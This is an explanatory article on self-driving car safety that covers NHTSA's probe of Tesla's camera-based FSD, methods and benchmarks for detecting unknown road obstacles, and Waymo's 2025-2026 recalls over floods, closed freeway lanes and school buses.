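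The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told investigators that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that happened while the system was on. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. When the agency upgraded the case in March 2026, it also began examining six more recent incidents.

Supervision matters here as it did in Williston, but the driver faces a different problem. A driver watching the road can notice glare or dust but cannot see what the cameras are recording, and so may not know that the software no longer detects a vehicle ahead that is still visible through the windscreen. A late warning leaves even an attentive driver little time to brake. If the logs support NHTSA's findings so far, the crashes involved both a perception failure and a design that left the driver, who was responsible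 for catching it, unaware of it.

The investigation is now an engineering analysis, the last investigative step according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). NHTSA then either seeks a recall or closes the case. NHTSA closed a separate inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas on 2 July, the same day it sent Tesla its information request, because it had found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

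Tesla had until 12 August to submit its answers on visibility, but on 5 August it asked for more time for some of them. NHTSA approved the partial extension a day later in its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). As of December 2026, that memo was the latest official step on record, and it did not include a decision on whether the software is defective.

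## How can a car detect an object it has no name for?

A car can stop for a ladder without recognising it, because it only has to detect that something solid is in the lane. In Tempe, Uber's software tracked the woman for more than five seconds while it switched between labels, and her movement alone would have been reason enough to brake.

Most methods for detecting unknown objects start with a network trained on known classes and look for parts of the scene that fit none of them. Other methods measure the shape of the surroundings and mark any occupied space, whatever the object is.

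### How researchers count mistakes

Methods that start with a trained network give every pixel or lidar point an anomaly score, then flag everything that scores above a threshold. Researchers call this anomaly segmentation and usually judge it by two metrics.

To compute average precision (AP), they lower the threshold step by step and record two quantities. Precision, *P*, is the share of flagged pixels that really belong to unknown objects. Recall, *R*, is the share of unknown-object pixels that the software has flagged. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall:

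AP = ∫ *P* d*R*.

A perfect detector gets 100%. A detector that gave random scores would get roughly the share of pixels that belong to unknown objects, about 0.1% in a typical road test.

The false positive rate at 95% detection (FPR95) is the share of normal pixels that the software flags at a single threshold, set just low enough to flag 95% of the unknown-object pixels. A lower figure is better.

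Even a detector that wrongly flags only 1% of normal pixels produces a lot of false alarms. *Lost and Found* (Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues, 2016) presents street images of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels with small obstacles on the road. Each image has about 2 million normal pixels, so the detector would wrongly flag 20,000 per frame. According to *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021), an average obstacle in these images covers about 0.08% of the picture, or 1,700 pixels. The detector would correctly flag about 1,600 of those, so only 7% of all flagged pixels would belong to the obstacle. Software can filter out isolated specks, but 20,000 pixels in one patch would look about as large as a car 30 metres ahead.

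### Softmax and energy

The simplest anomaly score is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the highest softmax probability the network gives to any class. A pixel to which the network gives a 99% probability of being road scores 0.01, and one whose most likely class gets only 40% scores 0.6.

As the mattress example showed, an unknown object can get a low anomaly score because the network gives it a high probability of being a car. Conversely, an ordinary vehicle may get a high score because the network is uncertain whether it is a car or a van. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, explain that scores of this kind do not distinguish uncertainty about ambiguous objects from uncertainty about unfamiliar ones.

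Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score based on logits, the raw class scores that a network computes before softmax. If *f*ⱼ is the logit for class *j*, the energy is

*E* = −ln Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ).

A higher energy suggests a less familiar object. Here are two objects and a network with three classes:

| | Object A | Object B |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 4, 1, 2 | 2, −1, 0 |
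| Sum of exponentials | 64.7 | 8.76 |
| Highest softmax probability | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Log of the sum | 4.17 | 2.17 |
| Energy | −4.17 | −2.17 |

Every logit for object B is 2 lower than the corresponding logit for object A. Softmax cancels this difference, so both objects get identical probabilities. Energy keeps the difference and gives B the higher anomaly score. The log of the highest probability equals the energy plus the largest logit, which is −4.17 + 4 for A and −2.17 + 2 for B. Both come to −0.17 because adding the largest logit cancels the difference in energy.

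Familiar objects tend to have low energy because training raises the logit of the correct class on the training examples. However, ordinary training does not guarantee that unknown objects will have high energy.

Liu and colleagues tested the idea on a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes of animals and vehicles. The network's top probability was 1.0 for one familiar picture and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, but the log-sums were further apart, at 11.19 and 7.11. The researchers then set thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar pictures. The softmax score wrongly accepted 51% of unfamiliar pictures and the energy score 33%, on average over six collections. Classifying small pictures one at a time is much easier than finding a few strange pixels in a street.

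Shoeb and colleagues tested the largest logit alone, a score closely related to energy, on street scenes. On a cleaned-up version of Lost and Found, it reached an AP of 60%, compared with 37% for a score computed from the same network's softmax probabilities.

### Training with pasted-in objects

Engineers can also train a network on examples of objects outside its classes. They cut objects out of a general image collection, often COCO, and paste them into street scenes. In one version, the network learns to assign equal probability to every class wherever a pasted object appears. With three classes, the target would be a third each, which gives the highest possible softmax anomaly score.

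Training can also act on the energy directly, a difference that *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) highlights. Liu and colleagues add a penalty to the usual loss:

max(0, *E*(known) − *m*₁)² + max(0, *m*₂ − *E*(outlier))².

The first term penalises known objects with energy above a limit *m*₁. The second penalises outliers, the examples from outside the classes, with energy below *m*₂. Suppose *m*₁ is −4 and *m*₂ is −1. If object A is known, its energy of −4.17 brings no penalty. If object B is an outlier, its energy of −2.17 is too low, and the penalty is (−1 + 2.17)², or about 1.4. Training therefore pushes B's energy up. In the photograph test, this training cut the share of unfamiliar pictures that the network wrongly accepted from 33% to about 3%.

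Pasted objects also help on streets. In Shoeb and colleagues' test on Lost and Found, the pasted objects raised the AP of the softmax-based score from 37% to 85%, but the network's score on known classes fell by about 2 percentage points. That drop matters because cars and pedestrians are far more common than fallen cargo. Shoeb and colleagues also ask whether an object still counts as unknown once a network has trained on things like it.

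Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, argue that when objects from other photographs are pasted into street scenes, the network can learn to look for odd textures, because the pasted objects usually have textures that don't occur in the scene. It may then overlook a rubbish bin in the middle of the lane, because bins are common at the roadside and their texture is familiar. Mu and colleagues instead cut objects from the background of street scenes and moved them onto the road, producing more than 6,000 images. When they added these to their other training data, AP on a separate set of road photographs rose modestly, from 92.1% to 94.1%, but the system still flagged a carriage and some distant mountains by mistake.

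### Regions that no class claims

Some networks divide an image into regions before naming them. Mask2Former, a widely used example, produces a fixed number of masks, often 100. Each mask has a strength between 0 and 1 at every pixel and a set of class probabilities. Let *mᵢ* be the strength of mask *i* at a pixel, and *pᵢ*(*k*) the probability that the mask shows class *k*. The total claim of class *k* on that pixel is

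*q*(*k*) = Σᵢ *pᵢ*(*k*) *mᵢ*.

Shoeb and colleagues describe a method called RbA, short for "rejected by all", that turns these claims into an anomaly score:

score = −Σₖ tanh *q*(*k*).

The tanh function keeps each class's contribution below 1. At an ordinary road pixel, a mask with a strength of 0.95 might be 98% likely to show road. Multiplying these gives a claim of 0.93, and the score is −0.73. At a pixel on a mattress, the road mask might have a strength of 0.10, and a mask that is 60% likely to show a car might have a strength of 0.15. Both claims are under 0.10, and the score is about −0.19. The higher score means the pixel is more anomalous. Unlike softmax probabilities, the claims don't have to add up to 1, so the claims for every class can be low at the same pixel.

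PixOOD, another successful method, compares small patches of the image with stored examples. de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, explain that it stores 1,000 typical patches for each class. For a new patch, it computes the class's logit and the distance to the nearest stored patch. It then calculates *F*(*c*), the fraction of genuine patches of class *c* that fit the class no better than the new one. The anomaly score is

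1 − maximum of *F*(*c*) over all classes *c*.

If a patch of mattress fits "road" worse than 98% of real road patches do, and fits every other class even worse, its score is 0.98. PixOOD needs no pasted objects, so it cannot come to depend on how they look.

### Comparing an image with its reconstruction

If a network mislabels a mattress as road, a second network can help reveal the error by redrawing the scene. The first network labels every pixel, and the second generates a new street image from those labels alone. Software then compares the new image with the original. The two look alike wherever the labels were right, but the new image shows asphalt in place of the mattress, and that difference becomes the anomaly score.

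The method's weak point is comparing the reconstructed image with the original, because even a good reconstruction differs in harmless ways. De Martino and colleagues note that complicated or repetitive textures cause false alarms. Later versions learn only what roads look like, or erase a patch of the image and fill it in from its surroundings. If the filled-in patch matches the original, the patch was probably ordinary road. These methods take several steps, and Shoeb and colleagues consider the delay a key disadvantage for use in a car.

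### Asking an image-text model

CLIP is a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. It converts an image and a phrase into lists of numbers, *u* and *v*, and measures how well the image and phrase match by the cosine of the angle between *u* and *v*, *u*·*v*/(|*u*||*v*|). Engineers can therefore compare an image with any phrase without training a new classifier.

*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) uses CLIP to check suspicious gaps in the area labelled as road. The program fills in the outline of Mask2Former's road mask and treats any holes in the mask as candidates. It crops the image around each hole and uses CLIP to compare the crop with 19 phrases, one for each known class, such as "a photo of a normal car on the road". If any phrase scores more than 80%, the program treats the hole as a known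 object and lowers its anomaly score to 0.05. Otherwise, it raises the score to 0.99.

On 100 images from Lost and Found, this raised AP from 17% to 67%. AP rose further, to 75%, when Yan and Elger added phrases such as "an unexpected object on the road". The second gain makes sense because CLIP also uses softmax, so a general phrase can take some of the probability that would otherwise go to the other phrases.

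CLIP can only check the candidates it receives. If the road mask covers a flat piece of debris, the mask has no hole there, and the debris never reaches CLIP. The program also relies on the observation that this network's 20th mask always shows the road. After retraining, engineers might have to find the right mask again.

### Marking space without naming what fills it

Boss's grid map in 2007 recorded that something was there without recording what it was. Pinggera and colleagues' detector also has no classes, but it uses two cameras 21 centimetres apart instead of lidar. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and the shift is

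*d* = *fB*/*Z*,

where *f* is the focal length (2,300 pixels for these cameras), *B* is the gap between them, and *Z* is the distance. At 20 metres, the shift is about 24 pixels.

For each small patch of the image, the program tests two explanations. The patch could be a piece of road, which is close to horizontal, or the front of an obstacle, which is close to upright. Each explanation predicts how the patch should look from the other camera. The program finds the best-fitting surface of each kind and reports an obstacle if

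ln *p*(images | upright) − ln *p*(images | road) > ln *γ*,

where *γ* sets how much better the upright surface has to fit. If the patch has too little texture for a reliable comparison, the program makes no decision.

Pinggera and colleagues could detect obstacles only 5 centimetres high from 20 metres away, with few false alarms. If the cameras are at height *H*, the top of an object of height *h* shifts (*fB*/*Z*)(*h*/*H*) more than the road visible just behind it. With cameras 1.2 metres above the road, this difference is roughly 1 pixel for a 5-centimetre object at 20 metres. At 85 metres, the stopping distance calculated earlier for a car at 65 mph, it is roughly a quarter of a pixel. For the 20-centimetre piece of timber from that calculation, it would still be almost 1 pixel, so cameras might detect the timber by shape alone, given enough light and texture.

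*Detecting Unexpected Obstacles for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) combined this kind of geometry with a network trained to detect small obstacles by their appearance. Lidar measures shape without needing texture or daylight, which is why *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) describes it as promising for detecting unknown objects.

A 3D occupancy network divides the space around the car into small cubes, called voxels, and estimates the probability *q* that something fills each one. Engineers can use lidar recordings to work out which voxels were really full, without naming what filled them. The training loss for a voxel is −ln *q* if it was full and −ln(1 − *q*) if it was empty. The voxels containing an unlabelled mattress still count as full because laser pulses bounced off it, whereas a closed-set detector would learn to treat the mattress as background.

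The size of the voxels limits what the network can represent. A space 80 metres long, 80 metres wide and 6.4 metres high contains 640,000 voxels if each is 40 centimetres across. A plank 10 centimetres thick fills only a quarter of one voxel's height. Voxels 10 centimetres across would match the plank's thickness, but the network would have to compute 41 million of them.

An occupancy network can also be wrong about unfamiliar things, because it still learns from recordings what full and empty space look like. If it relies on cameras, it may mistake an unusual-looking object for empty space. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) points out that only methods that score individual lidar points tie every result to a real measurement. There is also less evidence on how well occupancy networks handle unknown objects than on how well pixel scores do. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026),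 the newest of the test sets, leaves an occupancy test with unknown objects to future work.

Geometric detection also works poorly for some hazards, such as dust and floodwater, and it can mark a plastic bag as an obstacle just as it would a concrete block.

### From Lost and Found to DriveOSS

Lost and Found was the first public dataset for small hazards and lost cargo. Pinggera and colleagues recorded 112 short videos in 13 street settings and annotated 2,104 frames. They used 37 types of obstacle, including a pallet and a football, and kept nine objects out of the training set so that they would be new in the test. They excluded objects less than 5 centimetres high from the results because they considered these harmless.

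Chan and colleagues later noted that the set labels children and bicycles as anomalies, although networks trained on Cityscapes, the standard collection of street images, have already learned to recognise both. They removed those images and some labelling mistakes, leaving 1,043 test images with only seven types of object.

*The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (2019) introduced artificial examples. One part contains real images from Lost and Found, and the other contains Cityscapes scenes with objects pasted into them. Pasting gives researchers variety without the danger of putting obstacles in traffic. But it favours networks trained on pasted objects, so Shoeb and colleagues left the pasted part out of their comparison.

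Chan and colleagues returned to real photographs in 2021 with the benchmark SegmentMeIfYouCan. Its anomaly track has 100 images from the web showing 26 types of strange object, such as animals and unusual vehicles, anywhere in the scene. The obstacle track has 327 images showing 31 types of object on the road, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, and some of these images were taken at night or in snow. The organisers keep the correct labels secret and score the entries themselves, which makes it harder to tune a method to the test.

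They also count whole objects, treating an obstacle as found if the flagged region overlaps it by more than a set amount. The results look much worse this way. The best method in 2021 had an AP of 85% and an FPR95 of 0.8% on the obstacle track, yet it missed 136 of the 388 obstacles, even though an overlap of just over 25% was enough. It also flagged 151 regions that were not obstacles. A large object has many more pixels than a small one, so a detector can get a good pixel score while missing many small objects.

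Results have since improved a great deal. In 2021, the plain softmax score had an AP of 28% and an FPR95 of 72% on the anomaly track. Mu and colleagues' method now has an AP of 96.6% and an FPR95 of 2.5%. On the obstacle track, they list several methods with an AP above 93% and an FPR95 of 0.2% or less.

The ranking of the methods depends heavily on the test. PixOOD has an AP of 94% on the real images in Fishyscapes, where Mu and colleagues' method gets 78%. On the anomaly track, PixOOD's AP drops to 69%, and its FPR95 is 54%. A method can also do well on one measure and badly on the other in the same test. In Shoeb and colleagues' comparison, the method with the second-highest AP on Lost and Found, 84%, had an FPR95 of 100%. It scores only the regions that an earlier program passes to it, so it probably gave some obstacles no score and would have had to flag every pixel to reach 95% detection.

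DriveOSS extends the problem to three dimensions. Yan and colleagues drove a car with six cameras and a lidar through 52 scenes in clear, cloudy, rainy and snowy weather and at night, and annotated 12,661 lidar scans. The training data covers 19 classes and contains no unknown objects. The test scenes add ladders, office chairs, shopping trolleys, cardboard boxes and other things outside those classes. The team placed some of them on or beside the road and came across others in normal driving. An object counts as unknown only if it is on or right next to a surface where people drive, park or walk.

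The results are far worse than on the image tests. The most balanced method, LIDO, had an FPR95 of 33% and an AP of 4%. Another had the highest AP, 13%, but an FPR95 of 100%. Energy also lost its advantage over the softmax score with one lidar network, where it wrongly flagged 83% of normal points at 95% detection, compared with 47% for softmax. Yan and colleagues found that no score was best for every network, so energy's success on small photographs may not carry over to a new sensor.

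Adding cameras gave no consistent benefit on DriveOSS, but Zhang and colleagues had more success on Spotting the Unexpected, another lidar dataset, recorded in clear daytime conditions. Their system lets camera images change the numbers that describe each lidar point by at most 10%, so that a bad image cannot overwhelm the lidar. It raised AP from LIDO's 28% to 36% and cut FPR95 from 35% to 11%. The cameras accounted for about 6 of the 8 points gained in AP, and further training of the lidar network accounted for the rest.

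An FPR95 of 11% is still high. The 1,960 test scans averaged 45 points each on unknown objects. When set to detect 95% of those points, the system also flagged about 10,500 normal points per scan.

The table below gives the method with the highest AP on each test, except for DriveOSS, where it shows the more usable LIDO.

| Test | Method | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | PixOOD, small version | 87.5% | 1.8% |
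| Fishyscapes, real obstacles | PixOOD | 93.6% | 0.5% |
| Fishyscapes, pasted objects | LARAD | 98.0% | 0.04% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | LARAD | 96.6% | 2.5% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | MultiShiftSeg | 95.3% | 0.07% |
| Spotting the Unexpected (lidar and cameras) | ReinSeg | 35.7% | 10.6% |
| DriveOSS (lidar) | LIDO | 4.4% | 32.7% |

The gap between image and lidar results arises partly because the lidar tests score points all around the car, while Lost and Found and the obstacle track score only the road. Unknown objects also return very few lidar points, which lowers AP.

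### What the scores leave out

Scoring only the road can make a detector's test results look much better. De Martino and colleagues tested the PixOOD method on the Lost and Found dataset, first scoring only the road, as is usual, and then the whole frame. Average precision fell from 87.5% to 0.2%, barely better than random, and the false positive rate at 95% recall rose from 1.8% to 70%. They attribute the worse results to false alarms on everything beside the road. They tried only two versions of one method, so other methods may do better. A car could also use a separate network to find the road and ignore everything else, but it could then miss an obstacle if that network left out the area around it.

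The obstacles are mostly staged. According to *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023), the makers of the obstacle track put objects on the road and photographed them. Chan and colleagues chose images in which road surrounds each object. Debris on a motorway may be bouncing, broken or half hidden behind a lorry, but Shoeb and colleagues explain that safety rules for recording keep such scenes out of the test sets.

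Most tests score each video frame separately. A real car gets many frames, and its tracker can discard a false alarm that appears in only one of them, so these tests may make a detector look worse than it would be in use. They can also hide a serious fault. A detector that finds an obstacle only in the last half of the video can score about the same as one that finds it in every second frame, but it leaves the car much less time to brake.

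Distance matters for the same reason. By the earlier braking calculation, a car that first detects an obstacle at 20 metres can stop in time only if it is travelling at about 29 mph or less. Zhang and colleagues tested detection only up to 50 metres, which allows about 48 mph. Neither distance is enough at motorway speeds. When calculating object-level scores, the organisers also discard flagged regions smaller than 50 pixels to reduce noise, which removes some detections of distant objects. In the Lost and Found images, an object 20 centimetres wide and high covers only about 29 pixels at 85 metres, so a detector that marked it perfectly would get no credit.

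The published scores also don't measure computing time. Mu and colleagues list RbA at about 5.5 frames per second on a powerful data-centre chip. At 65 mph, a car travels more than 5 metres between results. De Martino and colleagues sped up PixOOD from about 4 frames per second to 75 on a computer small enough for a vehicle by moving the scoring step from the main processor to the graphics chip and compiling the network for that hardware. Both speeds are for a small version of the network and images shrunk to 640 pixels across. At that size, the piece of timber at 85 metres would be less than 2 pixels tall. In their tests on railway scenes, shrinking the images from 1,792 pixels cut the AP of one version from 57% to 11%, although another version lost only 4 points.

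A real car also doesn't have the correct answers needed to choose the best threshold. The standard procedure in SegmentMeIfYouCan is to use the threshold that works best on the test images. Yan and colleagues chose their thresholds on separate scenes and kept them fixed for the test, which is closer to what an engineer has to do. With those thresholds, the points flagged by the best method overlapped the real unknown objects by only about 1%, and many correctly labelled cars and road surfaces became "unknown".

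A high anomaly score doesn't mean an object is dangerous. An empty plastic bag may score higher than a block of concrete, but a car should brake much harder for the block. Shoeb and colleagues add that a car should respond differently to an animal than to lost cargo, because the animal may move. They also say there has been little research on how a planner should use these detections.

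## Why did robotaxis drive into floods and closed lanes in 2026?

Between late 2025 and November 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis drove into floodwater and closed freeway lanes, and passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. In at least some of these incidents, the software had detected the hazard but the car kept going, so a better detector for unknown objects would not have helped.

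Waymo had to report each recall to NHTSA, and its filings are the best public evidence of what went wrong, although the company wrote them and left out a lot. One possible explanation is a perception failure, where the software did not detect the water, sign or cones. The other is that the software detected them but misjudged what they meant or prioritised something else.

### The flood of 20 April

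On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to get through and "proceeded at reduced speed". The recall covers the risk that Waymo's cars will slow down for a flooded lane on faster roads but not stop.

The car slowed down in response to the water, so it had not mistaken the flood for a flat road, which floodwater can resemble. The software may not have been able to determine the water's depth. Cameras and lidar cannot easily measure the depth of muddy water from a distance, and people are bad at judging it too. When the depth is uncertain, the safe response is to stop. Slowing down makes sense for a large puddle, but in a deep flood it only delays the car getting stuck or starting to float.

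Waymo did not explain why the software slowed the car without stopping it. The defect affected only faster roads, where other traffic may run into a stopped car, so the software may have treated stopping as the greater risk. Waymo also did not give the depth of the water, the car's speed as it drove on, or, most importantly, the distance at which the software first detected the flood. A car travelling at 40 mph needs about 49 metres to stop, based on the braking figures used earlier for a wet road. If the software detected the flood from further away than that, the car had room to stop and the failure was entirely in how the software responded.

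Waymo restricted its cars the same day. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep them out of conditions where they were more likely to meet a flood on a faster road, and applied these limits to all 3,791 vehicles in the recall. The limits make the cars less likely to meet a flood but do not change how they respond to one, and a burst water main could still flood a faster road on a dry day.

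The limits were meant to be temporary. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter dated 11 May, required Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy. Waymo had apparently not filed one by early December 2026, more than seven months after the flood.

### Thirteen construction zones in April and May

The problems with closed roads began in Phoenix on 11 April, when a Waymo car drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo calls these zones "pre-planned" in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), so someone knew about the closures before the cars arrived. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars learned of closures and responded to them.

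On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones closing off part of a freeway and into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again. None of the 13 incidents caused a collision or an injury, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) notes that the cars could also keep driving at speed once they were inside a construction zone. A car passes a closure sign in a few seconds and may get only one chance to read it, but inside the zone it passes many cones, often with parked machinery beside them. The software therefore had more evidence of its mistake the further the car went.

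Waymo said its cars entered freeway construction zones in the Bay Area because the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zones, or both. Waymo did not name the other hazards, but merging traffic is a plausible one, because a closed lane beside a busy merge may be the only lane without traffic. "The Waymo started freaking out as we got closer to the merge," said Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars (The Washington Times, 2026), although a passenger can't tell what the software is responding to.

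### What the June update changed

A simplified planner shows how poor recognition and wrong priorities can produce the same manoeuvre. Suppose the software estimates the probability *q* that the next lane is closed, and driving in a closed lane carries a penalty *C*. Staying in the current lane carries a penalty *H*, because a lorry is merging into it. The car moves across if

*qC* < *H*.

Suppose *H* is 30 and *C* is 100. If the software is 90% sure that the lane is closed, the expected penalty for moving across is 90, which is more than *H*, so the car stays where it is. If the software is only 20% sure, the expected penalty is 20, and the car enters the closed lane because the software failed to recognise the closure. If the engineers had set *C* at 25, the expected penalty would be 22.5 even at 90%, and the car would enter a lane that the software had correctly recognised as closed.

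Waymo has not published how its planner weighs such risks, but it described its June update in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo promised only general improvements in the first version, submitted on 17 June, but gave more detail in the amended version of 2 July. The update made the software better at recognising construction zones, which would raise *q* in the example, and gave those zones more weight against other freeway hazards, which would raise *C*. It also made a car slow down if the software detected that it might already be in a construction zone, which limits the harm if the other two changes fail.

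Waymo also made changes outside the driving software. It improved how it identified planned closures and let remote assistance staff do more when a car entered one. It installed the new software between 16 and 29 June and began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, presumably with cars that already had it.

The company sensibly treated both possible causes at once, so nobody outside it can tell from the remedy which one was to blame.

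### Eleven more entries and a ban

By October the cars were entering closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's documents list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes marked closed with cones. It is unclear whether those cars already had the update.

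They are probably the three cars that, according to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The DMV also cited an incident on Highway 280, where a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles during a traffic break (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). During a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, often so that a crew can clear debris or a crash further on (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). According to Rivers, the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

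A traffic break is hard for software that looks for free space, because the road beyond the patrol car is empty and no cone or sign marks it as closed. The patrol car's movement is the only signal to stay back. The Waymo almost certainly detected the patrol vehicles, which are large and brightly lit, but it treated them as slow traffic to pass.

California's DMV, which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways effective 11 November, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". The restriction covers both testing and the taxi service (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026) and will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere. It had offered freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix,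 Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles over closed freeway lanes. It had not finished a remedy, so it kept the cars off freeways in the meantime.

It is hard to tell whether the June update helped. The cars entered 13 closures in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, so the frequency barely changed. However, Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and it may have driven many more freeway miles in the autumn. If so, the rate per mile fell. Waymo's autumn count starts on 1 October, so it doesn't cover the summer.

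Of the 24 entries, 15 happened on three days (19 April, 18 May and 9 November). Isolated errors would have been spread more evenly. The pattern suggests that the software failed repeatedly at certain closures, in one car after another, much as two Waymo cars had hit the same towed pickup a few minutes apart. A company that learns within minutes that one of its cars has entered a closure can send the rest of the fleet another way, which would be a partial remedy that doesn't depend on better perception.

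### Waymo's reply

Waymo told Paoletto that the Highway 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, that it was working with the DMV to resume freeway driving, and that it had paused freeway driving elsewhere to "evaluate our performance". In the statement Wilkins quotes, Waymo called the November recalls "standard steps" in its approach to safety and pointed to data on the crashes its cars avoid. Those data cover all of Waymo's driving, so a couple of dozen entries into closed lanes would hardly affect them, even if each one had been very dangerous.

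The absence of injuries is weak evidence that these entries were safe. Even if one entry in ten led to a collision, a run of 24 without one would happen about 8% of the time. The uncertainty is larger than this suggests, because entries by several cars into the same closure on the same day are not independent. The danger also depends on who is in the lane, since a car that drives at speed through an empty closure without harming anyone could kill a worker if it did the same an hour later.

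### The officer who went out of sight

On the same day, Waymo filed another recall, also of 4,488 vehicles, over intersections where a person directs traffic. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Rivers describes the defect as failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo finished installing a fix on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

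The car followed the officer's signal, so the software had evidently interpreted it correctly. The software had trouble continuing to follow the instruction once the officer was out of sight, for example behind a passing bus. The cars of 2007 had similar trouble with memory. MIT's software treated a waiting car as a new arrival after losing track of it for a moment, and Boss's software kept detecting a dust cloud that had already settled.

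Engineers have to choose how long a car should keep following an officer's instruction to stop after it loses sight of the officer. If the software drops the instruction after two seconds, the car can drive into cross traffic when a passing bus blocks its view for longer than that. The car may wait at the junction long after the officer has left if the software never drops the instruction. A human driver would look for other signs, such as whether cross traffic is still moving. Waymo has not disclosed which approach it took.

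### School buses

Waymo's fullest explanation of an error is in an earlier filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Drivers in the United States generally must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars stopped or began to stop, then set off again too soon.

Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intended to do. With this method, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car to clear the path. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the new method was introduced.

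The software had detected the bus and already responded to it, but wrongly prioritised getting out of the way over staying where it was. Waymo reversed that priority in an update to all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. The company knew of 12 traffic citations for the behaviour and no collisions.

But the cars kept passing school buses. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that school officials in Austin, Texas, counted at least five violations after the update, while Waymo maintained that its cars now did better than human drivers. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering nearly 3,000 cars to find out whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix.

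The incident that prompted NHTSA's first investigation, in 2025, fits the behaviour in the recall. In its letter to Waymo, NHTSA described a car that did not stay stopped for a school bus and passed in front of it after coming out of a side street to the bus's right. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* places the incident in Atlanta on 22 September, the date of the first event that Waymo later traced to the ranking error. The violations after the update could mean that it did not fully correct that error, or that a second error also sends cars past stopped buses.

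### Perception or priorities?

The incidents do not all support the same explanation:

| Incident | What the software had detected | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| School buses in the 2025 recall | The bus, its lights or its stop arm | Priorities |
| Flood, April 2026 | Water that might be too deep | Response to uncertainty |
| Phoenix ramps, April 2026 | Not stated | Recognition of closure signs |
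| Bay Area cones, May 2026 | Not stated | Recognition, priorities or both |
| Traffic break, November 2026 | Almost certainly the patrol vehicles | Interpretation |
| Officer at an intersection | The officer, until something blocked the view | Memory |

The Phoenix entries are the most likely to involve a perception failure, because Waymo wrote that the cars "did not recognize" the signs, but that wording is ambiguous. The cars may have failed to detect the signs at all. They may also have detected the signs without reading the text, or read the text without connecting it to the ramp, which the prior map would normally show as open.

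The seven cars in the Bay Area probably detected the cones and steered between them, like the planner in the earlier example, because they drove through without a reported collision. In an ordinary lane change, a car shifts sideways at roughly 1 metre per second, so a car 2 metres wide takes about 2 seconds to cross a line. At 65 mph, it travels 58 metres in that time. If the cones stood 15 metres apart, a car that had not detected them would hit about four.

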